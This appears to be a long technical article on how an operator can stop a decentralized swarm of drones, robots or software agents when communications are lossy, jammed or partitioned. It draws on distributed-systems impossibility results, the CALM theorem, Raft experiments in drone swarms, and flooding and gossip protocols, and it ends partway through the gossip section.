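# Sending a shutdown order through a decentralized swarm when communications are degraded

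## What a halt order must achieve, and what can go wrong

A decentralized swarm is a group of autonomous units (drones, ground robots, boats or software agents) that coordinate by passing messages to one another, with no fixed central link. A halt order is a message telling every unit to stop its mission and enter a defined stopped state. An operator may send one because the job is finished, because people have walked into the area, or because the swarm is doing something nobody intended. Stopping a single remote-controlled machine takes a working radio link and a machine that responds to the order. In a swarm, many units may be beyond the operator's radio range, so the order reaches them only if other units, called relays, pass it on.

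An operator can probably stop a swarm easily with a broadcast message if the links work well and no robot has been compromised. *A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) describes a hypothetical swarm of 100 small floating robots that monitor pollution in an enclosed harbour, which an operator on the harbourside can "easily" stop with a message broadcast through the swarm. This is no longer easy when the links drop most messages, when a jammer covers half the water, or when somebody has reprogrammed the one robot that could relay the order to ten others.

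### Swarms and fleets

People use the word "swarm" loosely. According to JAPCC's *Defining the Swarm*, NATO's uncrewed-aircraft community set out to write an official definition but soon ran into difficulty because different communities understood the word differently. *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, uses a broad definition that covers any three or more drones that carry out a mission together with little human attention, whether they follow preprogrammed paths, take commands from a ground station or collaborate using shared information. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, defines a swarm as the software and hardware that let one operator control many platforms. Serhii Kupriienko, whose company Swarmer makes swarm software for use in Ukraine, is much stricter. According to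 Ukraine's Arms Monitor, he reserves the word for groups in which every member has full information about the others and can decide independently, with no leader and no single point of failure.

A halt order is hard to carry out in a strictly decentralized swarm because there is no central system to switch off. In a drone light show, one central system sends positions to every aircraft, so whoever runs that system can end the show. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a decentralized system as one in which each unit operates independently and makes decisions based on local information. A halt order therefore has to take effect in every unit separately.

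A large group of drones is not necessarily a swarm. In Operation Spider's Web on 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched roughly 100 small drones at Russian airbases, each reportedly with its own pilot, according to the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026). To call off the attack, each pilot would have had to stop one drone, and no drone would have had to relay the order to another. Such drones can still be hard to stop. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, when the signal lagged, dropped out or was jammed, onboard autonomy switched on and took the drone to its target. Engineers call what a unit is programmed to do when it loses contact with its operator its lost-link behaviour, and in this case it was to continue the attack.

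There are good military reasons to build machines this way. Enloe, writing from inside the US Air Force, argues in *Designing for Doctrine* that drones in a swarm should navigate and avoid collisions on their own, because a swarm that needs constant data is likely to fail when communications degrade. Enloe also wants the swarm to remain controllable in flight. These goals conflict in a communications blackout, because a swarm that can finish its mission without outside contact can still finish it when a halt order fails to arrive.

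### How the order travels

In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, Taranta, Seiwert and colleagues (2023) describe RISE, a Northrop Grumman system with more than 250 networked air and ground vehicles, built for a programme run by DARPA, the US military research agency. They changed network designs partway through, and their reasons show how each design affects an order.

Direct broadcast is the simplest way to send a halt order. Every unit in range receives the operator's message at almost the same time, and no unit depends on another to pass it on. But a unit behind a hill receives nothing, and these designs typically have no relays to reach it.

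In an access-point network, units talk only to a fixed station, which retransmits their messages to the rest. RISE began with this design on ordinary Wi-Fi, and the dense concrete of the urban training sites left large dead zones. In CCAST, a parallel system in the same DARPA programme, two neighbouring robots could exchange messages only if each had a live connection to the access point.

In a mesh network, units forward messages for one another, so a robot in a doorway can relay the order to a robot in the cellar. RISE moved to a mesh for this reason, but all the radios share the same frequencies. With the original messaging software, the network became practically unusable beyond a few tens of units because so many simultaneous transmissions collided and had to be resent. The team wrote its own messaging software to replace it.

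For the emergency stop, Taranta and colleagues kept an out-of-band channel, a radio path separate from the mesh, through which the operator can make every aircraft land and disarm. But the channel shares the 2.4 GHz range with the mesh radios, so noise across that whole range would degrade both.

### Reach, bind, confirm

A halt order must *reach* each unit and *bind* it, meaning that the unit stops, and the operator must be able to *confirm* that it has stopped. Some operators also require that all units stop at the same moment and that no false order can stop them.

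Suppose an operator orders 100 drones to land at noon. The order never reaches Drone 17, which is behind a building, but its lost-link behaviour lands it anyway, and the operator knows it is down because a spotter sees it on the grass. The order reaches Drone 42 but does not bind it, because someone has rewritten its software, and the operator watches it fly on by radar. Strictly, there is no halt to confirm in this case, so the operator can only know that the drone is still flying or wrongly believe that it has stopped. Drone 63 receives the order and lands behind a hedge, but its reply never gets through, so the operator cannot tell that it has landed.

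Suppose all 100 drones land and report, but the last does so forty seconds after the first. That delay is harmless if the drones are scattered over a field, but a gap that long between two drones carrying a beam would cause an accident. Even if the order reaches every drone, they all land in the same second and every reply comes back, the sender may be an impostor. Each check that a unit runs before obeying helps guard against impostors, but it also adds another way for a genuine order to fail.

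Safety law already applies several of these requirements to ordinary machines. Under the EU's new Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026), nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command, and a remote-controlled machine must respond only to signals from its intended control units. The person supervising an autonomous mobile machine must get a complete and accurate view of its operation and position. This last requirement can be hard to meet. On the RISE operator's screen, a unit's status changes to "unknown" after seven seconds without a signal from it, and unknown and killed units both appear in orange.

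### Hard stops and soft stops

A hard stop cuts power or thrust at once, while a soft stop makes the unit land, park or loiter under control. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes a finer scale used in industrial robotics, which comes from the standard IEC 60204-1. Category 0 is a hard stop that removes power immediately. Categories 1 and 2 are soft stops that bring the robot to a controlled halt, after which category 1 removes power and category 2 leaves it on.

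A multicopter stays in the air only while its motors turn, so it cannot be stopped abruptly in flight the way a robot arm bolted to the floor usually can. *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a manual page for the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, warns that the kill switch stops all motors and that a flying vehicle "will start to fall". The pilot has five seconds to reverse the command, but a fall from 100 metres takes about four and a half seconds, ignoring air resistance.

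The effect of the same autopilot's gentler settings depends on the airframe. In hold mode, a multicopter hovers, while a fixed-wing aircraft circles because it needs forward speed to stay in the air. Holding only delays the stop, since either aircraft will eventually run out of battery or fuel. A multicopter can land on almost any flat patch beneath it, but a fixed-wing aircraft needs a landing strip, a parachute or a long glide.

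In most places, a ground robot can stop safely by braking and switching off. On a slope it also needs a brake that holds without power, and in a warehouse it may stop across an exit route, a hazard that Hunt and Hauert raise. Killing a software agent's process can leave a payment half made or a file locked, and jobs that the agent has already handed to other computers keep running. A soft stop would let the agent finish or undo the current step and refuse new ones. The stopped state must also prevent a restart, because many servers automatically relaunch a program that stops. Under a similar rule for emergency stops in the Machinery Regulation, releasing the stop device may permit a restart but must not cause one.

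Designers usually give too little thought to the state in which a swarm should stop. In Hunt and Hauert's checklist, harbour robots that receive the order gather in one area for collection. A few questions later, Hunt and Hauert warn that the robots could damage boats or the harbour if they all accumulate in one place. They propose safeguards against dense crowding, but those safeguards would have to keep working during the halt.

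Soft stops generally need working navigation, motors and software, and the operator may be stopping the unit because one of these has gone wrong. *RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every robot has a "Safe Mode", which may be anything from a simpler controller to a kill switch that disconnects the motors. A simpler mechanism requires the operator to trust less of the robot. In a mesh, however, a hard stop that also cuts power to the radio removes the unit as a relay, perhaps before it has passed the order on.

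### What can fail

Whether a halt order can succeed depends first on the communication links. Engineers describe a link by how many messages it loses and how long it takes to deliver them, and a link can be both lossy and slow.

| Condition | What happens to messages | Consequence for a halt order |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Every message arrives | One transmission is enough |
| Fair-lossy | Any message may vanish, but infinitely many arrive if the sender keeps sending forever | Repetition works eventually, with no deadline |
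| Bounded delay | Messages that arrive do so within a known time | The operator can set a deadline for replies |
| Unbounded delay | Messages may take any length of time | A late reply and a missing one look the same |
| Jammed | An adversary's noise drowns them | Repetition may achieve nothing until the noise ends |
| Partitioned | Nothing passes between one group of units and another | The order cannot enter the group that is cut off |

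Software can partly compensate for a poor link. RISE sends its important messages with sequence numbers, and each device regularly announces the latest number it has sent. A receiver that detects a gap requests the missing message. This makes a lossy link nearly reliable as long as some traffic gets through in both directions, but it doesn't help devices that a partition has cut off from each other.

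Units can crash or go silent. A crashed unit has permanently stopped computing. That may be a safe stop for a floating robot, but the swarm loses a relay, and the motors of a badly designed vehicle may keep following their last command. A silent unit still works but does not send messages, perhaps because its transmitter is broken. It may have received the order and obeyed it. The operator may be unable to distinguish between a crashed unit, a silent unit and a bad link.

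A compromised unit can do anything, including ignoring the order, refusing to relay it, falsely reporting that it has stopped, or sending conflicting information to different neighbours. Researchers call such units Byzantine. Even a few can do serious damage. Gandhi and colleagues simulated 125 robots moving as a flock towards a destination and had 10 of them impersonate others and report false positions. The uncompromised robots avoided obstacles that did not exist and stayed away from the destination. Even robots that had never exchanged a message with a compromised one went astray, because they were reacting to neighbours that had.

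Any guarantee about a halt order depends on such assumptions. Typically, if relays can recognize a genuine order and keep repeating it, the links are fair-lossy, and the operator and the uncompromised units stay connected through one another, then every uncompromised unit eventually receives the order. This is true but weaker than an operator might hope, because it sets no deadline and does not cover compromised units. The impossibility theorems show how much of this weakness no protocol can remove. Gandhi and colleagues are unusually open about their assumptions. Their adversary can reprogram a limited number of robots but cannot alter the hardware, and they concede that someone with a soldering iron and enough time could defeat the scheme.

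### One hundred units

Suppose one operator wants to stop every unit in a swarm of 100. That size is plausible, since one RISE user controlled 174 vehicles in a 2021 field experiment. Ukrainian swarms have been smaller, with most missions using three drones and tests reaching 25, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*.

Let *p* be the loss rate, the chance that any one transmission over a link fails to arrive, and let *f* be the number of compromised units. The simplest case has *f* = 0 and every unit in direct radio range. If losses are independent, a unit misses all of *k* repeated broadcasts with probability *p*^*k*, and all 100 units receive at least one copy with probability (1 − *p*^*k*)^100. At a loss rate of one half, a single broadcast leaves about 50 units running, and the operator needs 14 broadcasts for a 99% chance of reaching everyone.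 At a loss rate of nine tenths, the operator needs 88. That is still only seconds of radio time for a short message, so random loss by itself is manageable. But losses aren't independent when the cause is a jammer or a concrete wall, because a unit that missed the first copy is then very likely to miss the next 87 as well.

Repeating the order does not make compromised units obey. If 8 units in a swarm of 100 are compromised (*f* = 8, the same share as in the flocking simulation) and ignore the order, at most 92 will obey, however often the operator repeats it. If those eight also send back the expected reply, the operator's screen shows 100 units stopped.

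## What the impossibility theorems forbid, and what they allow

Since 1975, computer scientists have proved that no software can guarantee certain kinds of coordination among machines that exchange messages over unreliable links. These theorems still allow an operator to stop a decentralized swarm reliably, because most of them concern agreement, and stopping 100 units usually requires only delivery of the order. But some additions to the order that look harmless, such as a demand that all units stop together, turn delivery into an agreement problem.

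### Two Generals

Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the oldest of these results in 1975, as a story about two groups of gangsters. Jim Gray gave it its usual name, the Two Generals, in 1978. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army on hilltops overlooking an enemy in the valley. The divisions win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet, and they can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

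Two drones carrying a beam are in a similar position, because they must descend together or not at all. Drone A has just received the halt order and radios Drone B to descend at noon. A cannot safely descend without confirmation that B got the message, so B replies. But B cannot safely descend without confirmation that its reply arrived, so A must acknowledge the reply, and so on.

To prove that no cleverer exchange would work, suppose that some protocol works, so that whenever one drone descends, the other does too. The drones follow fixed rules, and neither descends if no message gets through.

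1. Take any run in which both drones descend, and look at the last message that arrived before they did. Say that A sent it to B.
2. Now suppose that the link loses this message and all later ones. A cannot tell the difference, because no message reaches it afterwards in either case. A therefore descends as before.
3. Since the protocol works, B must descend too, although it never received the message. The drones have managed with one message fewer.
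4. Repeat the argument with the message that is now last, and then with the one before it. Eventually the drones descend without having received any message at all, which contradicts their rules.

If messages can be lost, the only protocol that never leaves one drone alone with the beam is one in which neither drone ever descends. Perfect clocks and a thousand acknowledgements would not change this. Letting the drones descend at different times doesn't help either. Halpern and Moses show, for two generals coordinating an attack, that no protocol that ever leads to an attack can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other eventually will.

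The theorem matters only when acting alone causes harm. Drones scattered over a field can each land as soon as they receive the order, without waiting to hear about the others, so the theorem does not apply to them. It also doesn't prevent the operator from learning that a drone has landed, since one reply that gets through is enough. The drone won't know that its reply arrived, but it rarely needs to.

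### Common knowledge and stopping at the same instant

Halpern and Moses explain the generals' difficulty in terms of knowledge. They define a machine as knowing a fact if the fact is true in every situation consistent with what the machine has observed. *E*φ means "everyone knows φ", *E*²φ means "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. A fact φ is common knowledge, written *C*φ, if *E*ᵏφ holds for every *k*.

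Each message that arrives adds at most one level of knowledge. When A's message reaches B, B knows of the plan. When B's reply reaches A, A knows that B knows. The drones can reach any finite level this way, but a simultaneous stop requires infinitely many.

To prove that requirement, suppose both drones are descending now. A follows fixed rules, so it would also descend in any other situation that looked the same to it. The protocol is correct, so B would be descending in all those situations too. Therefore A knows that both are descending, and by the same reasoning so does B. Since this holds whenever both descend, both also know that both know it, and so on through every level of knowledge.

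Halpern and Moses prove that when message delivery is not guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have become common knowledge without any messages. The same holds if every message arrives but may take arbitrarily long.

Even a small uncertainty about message delay can prevent machines from reaching common knowledge. Suppose every message arrives either immediately or after exactly ε seconds, and has no timestamp. The sender must wait ε seconds before it can be sure that the receiver knows. The receiver can't tell whether its copy was fast or slow, so it must allow for that wait, and the sender must then allow for the receiver's allowance. Each further round of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another ε seconds. If ε is 50 milliseconds, the machines gain twenty such rounds a second, but no finite number of rounds is enough for common knowledge.

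A shared clock removes this problem if every message arrives within a known time. The operator can then send "stop at noon" early enough that the order is common knowledge by noon. Real clocks always disagree slightly, so strictly speaking Halpern and Moses's theorem rules out common knowledge in any practical system, and even among people in a room. This matters less in engineering than it sounds, because two drones carrying a beam can probably tolerate stopping a few milliseconds apart. Drones can stop within a fixed interval of one another if delivery is certain and its delay has a known limit.

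A swarm with a shared clock can also stop together in complete radio silence if its operator loaded a stop time before launch. As Halpern and Moses point out, machines that share a clock have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. Expiring permits are an extension of this idea.

### How much a coin toss helps

The Two Generals proof assumes fixed rules. In *A Tradeoff Between Safety and Liveness for Randomized Coordinated Attack Protocols*, Varghese and Lynch (1992) let the machines toss coins and accept a small chance of disagreement. The machines exchange messages in *R* rounds. An adversary chooses in advance which messages to destroy, and may destroy all of them, but cannot see the coins. Each machine starts with a 1 (ready to stop) or a 0 (not ready), and the protocol must meet three conditions:

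- If any machine starts with 0, none stops.
- If all start with 1 and every message arrives, all stop.
- Whatever the adversary does, the chance that some stop and others don't is at most ε.

Varghese and Lynch found a protocol with ε = 1/*R* and proved that no protocol could do better than 1/(*R* + 1). In *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that ε is always at least 1/*R*, so the original protocol is optimal.

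It works by keeping the level a machine must reach before stopping secret from the adversary. One machine secretly picks a random key *k* between 1 and *R* and attaches it to its messages. Each machine tracks its information level. It reaches level 1 when it has heard from every other machine, directly or through others, level 2 when it knows that all the others have reached level 1, and so on. At the end, a machine stops if it knows that everyone was ready and its level is at least *k*. The levels of two machines never differ by more than one, so they disagree only if the key equals the higher level. Since the adversary doesn't know the key, it has one chance in *R* of causing a disagreement.

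Nothing does better, and Lehnherr and Rajsbaum show why with a series of runs leading from one in which no message arrives to one in which all do. In the first run, a machine must not stop, since another might have started with 0. In the last, it must stop. Each run looks the same as the next to one of two machines, so that machine's chance of stopping is the same in both. The other machine's chance can differ from it by at most ε, or they would disagree too often. The chance of stopping therefore has to rise from 0 to 1 in *R* steps of at most ε, so ε must be at least 1/*R*.

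This method needs many rounds to make a split very unlikely. Reducing the risk to 1% takes 100 rounds, and reducing it to one in a million takes a million rounds, or nearly three hours at ten milliseconds a round.

But the bound is for the worst possible pattern of losses. If losses are random and independent, repeating the message soon overcomes them, as in the earlier calculation for 100 units. The bound matters when an adversary chooses which messages are lost. Encryption then matters too, because an adversary who could read the key would know exactly when to cut the link. An adversary who cannot destroy every message is less of a threat. If at least one message gets through in every round, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum's lower bound falls to a constant times 3^(−*R*), though they do not give a protocol that achieves it.

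### Agreement without time limits

Consensus is the task of making all working units agree on the same value, such as "land here" or "return to base". *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in a fully asynchronous system if even one unit may crash. This result is known as the FLP theorem.

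The assumptions are that every message arrives uncorrupted and exactly once, and that no unit sends false messages. But a message may take any length of time, and units may run at any speed. The units have no synchronized clocks, so they cannot use time-outs, and none can tell a crashed unit from a slow one. Under these assumptions, any protocol that can produce either value, but never both in the same run, has some run in which no unit ever decides.

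The proof shows that bad timing can always postpone the decision. The swarm's state is called open if both values are still possible.

Some starting state must be open. If none were, each would fix the result in advance. The starting states can be lined up so that neighbours differ only in one unit's initial preference. Somewhere along the line, a state that leads to "land" must sit next to one that leads to "return". If the unit that differs between them crashes at the outset, the remaining units have the same information in both cases, so they must reach the same result, which is a contradiction.

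From an open state, the oldest waiting message can always be delivered, perhaps after some others, in a way that leaves the swarm in an open state. Otherwise, the order of some pair of steps would determine the result. If the two steps happen at different units, the swarm ends up in the same state either way, so their order cannot determine the result. If they happen at the same unit, suppose that unit pauses. The others must decide without it, because they cannot distinguish a pause from a crash. But when the unit resumes, its steps can still lead to either value, so the others could not have decided.

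Repeating this forever produces a run in which every message arrives and every unit keeps working, but no unit decides. Such a run is possible because the protocol has to allow for a crash, even if none occurs.

An operator whose aim is to deliver a halt order need not worry much about the theorem of Fischer and colleagues, because their model assumes that the order is delivered. In that model, a unit can send a message to all units at once, and if any working unit receives the message, all working units will. Consensus is still impossible under these conditions, so the theorem cannot explain why an order fails to arrive.

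Even for consensus, there are ways around the impossibility result. Aspnes's *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists randomization, timing assumptions, failure detectors (services that report which units seem to have crashed) and stronger ways of synchronizing. Most practical protocols rely on timing assumptions. These protocols never produce conflicting decisions, and they make progress whenever the network works well for long enough.

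### A jammer that moves

However, timing assumptions do not help if message losses can move from link to link. *Agreement in synchronous networks with ubiquitous faults* (Santoro and Widmayer, 2007) studies a network in which all units share a clock and each message arrives at the next tick or not at all, so a unit notices when an expected message is missing. At each tick, an adversary may destroy a limited number of messages and can choose different links each time.

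Two numbers describe the network. Let *d* be the largest number of neighbours that any unit has, and *c* the smallest number of links whose removal would split the network. Santoro and Widmayer prove that:

- with *d* losses per tick, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement even among a bare majority of the units;
- with at most *c* − 1 losses per tick, all units can agree.

Destroying *d* messages can silence any one unit for a tick, which is roughly what a narrow-beam jammer does as it sweeps from drone to drone. *Time Is Not a Healer, but It Sure Makes Hindsight 20:20* (Gafni and Losa, 2023) therefore treats the result as a close relative of the FLP theorem. In FLP one unit crashes, while here one unit per round fails to send.

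Suppose 100 units form a ten-by-ten grid whose edges wrap round, so that each has four neighbours and *d* = *c* = 4. The units send 400 messages per tick. If the adversary destroys four messages per tick (1%), no protocol can guarantee that 51 units will agree.

If the adversary can destroy only three messages per tick, simple repetition gets an order to every unit. At every tick, at least four links lead from units that have the order to units that lack it. At least one of those links works, so at least one more unit receives the order. All 100 units therefore have it within 99 ticks. This is well under the general limit that Santoro and Widmayer give for a network of *n* units, *c*(*n* − 2) + 1 ticks, which is 393 here.

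Delivery works almost as well with four losses per tick if the operator gives the order directly to two units instead of one. In this grid, any group of between 2 and 98 units has at least six links to the rest, so the adversary cannot stop the order from spreading until 99 units have it. All 99 can then stop, even though agreement among even 51 units cannot be guaranteed under the same conditions.

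These results are compatible because agreement also requires the units to settle on "no order" when there isn't one. In Santoro and Widmayer's protocol, any unit that starts with a 1 broadcasts it, and a unit that has heard nothing by a deadline concludes that nobody started with a 1. The adversary can undermine this conclusion by letting a message through to a few units at the last moment, but a unit obeying a halt order never has to conclude anything from silence.

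### Halted is a flag that units only ever set

The CALM theorem makes this difference exact. It states that a program can produce consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) defines a program *P* as monotonic if *S* ⊆ *T* implies *P*(*S*) ⊆ *P*(*T*), so more input never makes it retract any output. Results are consistent if they do not depend on when messages arrive or in what order. Coordination here means waiting for other machines to report that they have nothing more to add.

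Hellerstein and Alvaro illustrate the theorem with two tasks that look almost identical, deadlock detection and garbage collection. In a database spread over several machines, transactions may deadlock by waiting for one another in a circle. A machine that has seen the whole circle can announce a deadlock at once, because no further information will make the circle disappear. Garbage collection deletes data that nothing refers to any more. A machine that has seen no reference to an item must hear from all the others before it can safely delete the item, because one of them may hold a reference.

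A halt order resembles the deadlock. Let *S* be the set of messages a unit has received, and let *P*(*S*) = {halted} if *S* contains a genuine halt order, and the empty set otherwise. Further messages can add "halted" to the output but never remove it, so *P* is monotonic. Drone 12 may receive the order before a batch of position reports and Drone 80 after it, but both end up halted without needing to check whether the other has received the order.

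Monotonicity depends partly on what a unit claims while it is still running. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026), which extends the theorem to a much wider class of systems, gives the example of an election whose result stays blank until one candidate has a majority. The election is monotonic if the blank is not treated as a claim, but not if it counts as an announcement that nobody has won, because a later ballot can contradict that announcement. Likewise, a drone may keep flying because it has seen no halt order so far, but if it reports that "nobody has ordered a halt", it is making a claim it could establish only by hearing from every possible source of orders.

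Hellerstein also proves that a system can stay both consistent and available during a partition if and only if it passes a generalized test of monotonicity. Units on the operator's side of a split can therefore stop immediately, and those on the other side will stop when contact returns.

The theorem describes the units' final state if the messages arrive. Before they reach that state, some units will have stopped while others are still moving among them, which can cause collisions that monotonicity does not prevent.

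### What brings agreement back

The simplest way to lose these advantages is to allow a resume order. Suppose the operator sends a halt and, a minute later, a resume. Drone 12 receives them in that order and flies on. Drone 80 receives the same two messages in reverse order, because the halt took a slow path through several relays, and ends up parked. In the notation above, *P*({halt}) contains "halted" but *P*({halt, resume}) does not, so the program is no longer monotonic.

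The usual remedy is to number the orders. Each unit stores the highest number it has seen and ignores any order with a lower one. If the halt is order 7 and the resume is order 8, Drone 80 ignores the late halt and keeps flying, as Drone 12 does. The highest number seen can only grow, so every unit ends up obeying the same order once all the orders have arrived.

But order numbers only partly solve the problem. A unit acting on resume 8 may still be flying after halt 9 has been issued, and it can't tell from its own memory that halt 9 exists. The numbers also need a single issuer. If two operators each send an order 9, one a halt and the other a resume, the units can't tell which is newer. A rule that the halt wins a tie settles that case, but it fails once one operator, unaware of the other's halt, sends a resume numbered 10. And a unit that forgets its highest number when it reboots may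 obey an outdated order.

A technique from online shopping deals with the rival operators. Hellerstein and Alvaro discuss a shopping cart tracked by several servers, whose contents can end up wrong if "add" and "delete" arrive in different orders. Designers keep the deleted items in a second list that, like the list of added items, only grows. Checkout may still arrive before some of the changes, so the customer's browser attaches a manifest of every earlier change, and the server waits until it has processed them all. A resume order could similarly list the halts it cancels. Any halt missing from the list stays in force, so no operator can accidentally cancel a halt they have never seen.

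Even then, a unit can resume just before a new halt reaches it. A late halt is more dangerous than a late resume, because it leaves a machine moving among people rather than parked for longer than necessary. Where safety matters more than convenience, the best design probably has no resume order and requires someone to restart each unit by hand.

When a swarm receives conflicting orders, the drones must agree on which to follow if a mixture of responses would be harmful. For example, if one operator orders the drones to land where they are and another orders them back to base, half the swarm may descend through the flight path of the other half. Choosing between the orders is what Hellerstein calls a commitment, an irrevocable decision that rules out a possibility no remaining option covers. Choosing a leader is also a commitment.

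The units can vote on their own shutdown without consensus if votes cannot be withdrawn and each unit stops once it has seen 51 votes in favour. This rule is monotonic because further votes cannot undo a majority of the whole swarm. The need for consensus returns if units can change their votes or if the vote closes at a deadline. Drone 12 may have counted 51 votes by the deadline and Drone 80 only 50, in which case Drone 12 stops and Drone 80 flies on.

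Finally, an operator may demand that either all units stop or none do. This is the Two Generals' problem again, which database engineers know as the commit problem. Fischer and colleagues point out that every asynchronous commit protocol has a "window of vulnerability" in which one slow or unreachable machine can hold up all the others indefinitely. The demand makes sense for two drones carrying a beam, but it is perverse for a scattered swarm, because one broken radio would keep 99 healthy units running.

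### Consensus protocols in drone swarms

Researchers who want drones to agree often use Raft, a protocol designed for servers. As *D-CAST* (2024) describes it, the units elect a leader, which copies each command to its followers. A command takes effect when more than half of the followers have confirmed it. Raft resolves rival orders by having the leader put them in a single sequence, but it makes every command depend on a majority.

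When drones fly far apart, there is often no majority in contact with one another. Chen, Riad and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Fault-Tolerant Coordination in UAV Swarms for Offshore Wind Farm Inspection*, ran real Raft software on emulated drones with a radio range of 300 metres. They enlarged the wind farm along with the swarm, so the density of drones stayed roughly the same.

| Drones | Share of mission time in which Raft was available |
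|---|---|
| 3 | 59.2% |
| 5 | 24.1% |
| 7 | 6.5% |

Partitions made Raft unavailable, not ordinary packet loss. With three drones, Raft was unavailable for about 40% of the mission whether the network lost 5% of packets or 25%. The drones flew at random, which is a harsh test, and a tight formation would do much better. Still, a halt order that had to pass through Raft would have been stuck for more than 90% of the seven-drone mission, even though a relay could have delivered it directly to any drone within reach.

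Packet loss does slow Raft down when a majority of nodes is in contact. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Consensus Network*, tested a leader with six followers, two of which had crashed, and found that raising the loss rate from zero to 5% greatly increased the delay before commands took effect. A Raft variant built for flying networks with severe packet loss, described in *Robust Permissioned Blockchain Consensus for Unstable Communication in FANET*, reached consensus 35% more often than standard versions. But no variant can form a majority on the smaller side of a split network.

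Some swarm research sets this difficulty aside. In *SwarmRaft*, Dev, Madhwal and colleagues (2025) use Raft to help drones correct one another's positions when satellite navigation fails. They assume that every drone can always reach every other in time, which they say lets them concentrate on faulty sensors. Their simulations therefore provide no evidence that Raft would deliver a halt order under jamming.

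A swarm may well need consensus to divide up work or choose between plans, but the halt order should not require it. Any unit that receives a genuine order should stop at once, whether or not the swarm has a leader or a majority has agreed.

### The obstacle that remains

Resending the order overcomes random loss, waiting longer overcomes delay, and a second path gets around a crashed relay, but none of these helps while a partition keeps the order from reaching a unit. That unit has received exactly the same messages as it would have if the operator had sent nothing, so its software must behave the same way in both cases. No scheme of acknowledgements, votes or order numbers can change this, because all of them need messages to get through. A unit can still stop after a period of silence, but then it will also stop when the link fails and nobody wanted a halt.

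| Demand on the halt order | What limits it | What lifts the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every working unit eventually receives it | Partition | A path that keeps reopening, and endless repetition |
| All units that receive it end up stopped, whatever else arrives and when | Nothing, by the CALM theorem | No further assumption, as long as no order cancels a halt |
| All units stop or none do | Two Generals | Guaranteed delivery |
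| The same, with a small chance of error | The 1/*R* bound | More rounds, or losses that nobody chooses |
| All units stop at the same instant | The common-knowledge theorems | A shared clock with delivery by a known time, or a stop time loaded before launch |
| All units choose the same one of two rival orders | The FLP theorem | Limits on delay, failure detectors or coin tosses, with a majority in contact |
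| The same, while a jammer moves from unit to unit | The limit of *d* losses per tick | Fewer than *c* losses per tick |
| Units can halt and resume, whatever order the messages arrive in | The CALM theorem | Order numbers from a single issuer, though a unit may resume before a newer halt arrives |

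## Spreading the order from peer to peer by flooding and gossip

A halt order has to reach the units but doesn't require them to agree, so its success depends mostly on how they pass it on. Researchers have studied how machines relay messages since the 1970s, mainly to keep copies of databases up to date, and they can predict quite accurately how many machines a message will miss. But a unit that obeys a halt order may shut down, while a database server normally keeps running after it receives an update.

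### Flooding

In flooding, every unit that receives the order repeats it to all its neighbours. Each order carries a number and the operator's cryptographic signature, which relays can check but cannot forge. A unit stores only the newest order it has seen. When a message arrives, the unit:

1. drops it if the signature is invalid or the number is no higher than the stored one;
2. otherwise stores the new order in place of the old one;
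3. waits a few milliseconds, chosen at random so that neighbours do not all transmit at once, and broadcasts the order.

The flood ends by itself once every unit that received the order has transmitted it. A radio transmission reaches all neighbours in range, so a swarm of 100 needs only 100 relayed transmissions. In the ten-by-ten grid from the discussion of moving jammers, where the edges wrap round and each drone has four neighbours, the order reaches every drone in at most ten hops if no messages are lost.

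Losses hurt a sparse swarm much more than a dense one. In the grid, at a loss rate of one half, a drone whose four neighbours each transmit once has a 1 in 16 chance of missing every copy, so on average at least six drones in 100 keep flying. If each drone transmits three times, that chance falls to 1 in 4,096. On a very large grid of this kind where each drone transmits only once, the flood dies out close to where it started as soon as the loss rate exceeds one half.

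Suppose that all 100 drones are in range of one another and the loss rate is nine tenths. The operator's single broadcast reaches about ten drones, and their relays reach most of the others. Once the other 99 drones have each relayed the order, the chance that a given drone has missed every copy is 0.9^99, or about 1 in 34,000. An operator transmitting alone needed 88 broadcasts for a 99% chance of reaching everyone, so relaying hardly saves any radio time here. But the relayed copies come from 99 different places, so a wall that blocks the operator's signal probably doesn't block all of them.

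Flooding works badly when too many units transmit at once, because their messages collide, as they did in the RISE mesh. A single short order causes far less traffic than the constant exchange of positions, but both have to share the same channel.

### Push and pull gossip

Gossip limits traffic by having each unit contact only a few randomly chosen peers in each round. Eugster, Guerraoui and colleagues describe gossip algorithms by three parameters: how many messages a unit can store, how many times it forwards each one, and how many peers it sends the message to each time (the fan-out). Storage is hardly a constraint for a halt order, because a unit needs to keep only one message.

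In push gossip, a unit that has the order sends it to a random peer. In pull gossip, each unit contacts a random peer and requests any order newer than its own. Both can reach a whole swarm in a number of rounds that grows logarithmically with its size.

In push gossip with one peer per round, each unit that has the order sends it to one random peer each round. At first, nearly every copy goes to a unit that lacks the order, so the number of informed units doubles each round. Most of a swarm of *n* units therefore has the order after about log₂ *n* rounds. Near the end, almost all *n* units are sending, and each uninformed unit receives none of their messages with probability (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*, which is close to 1/*e*, or 37%. The number of uninformed units therefore shrinks by a factor of about *e* each round, and reaching the last one takes about ln *n* more rounds.

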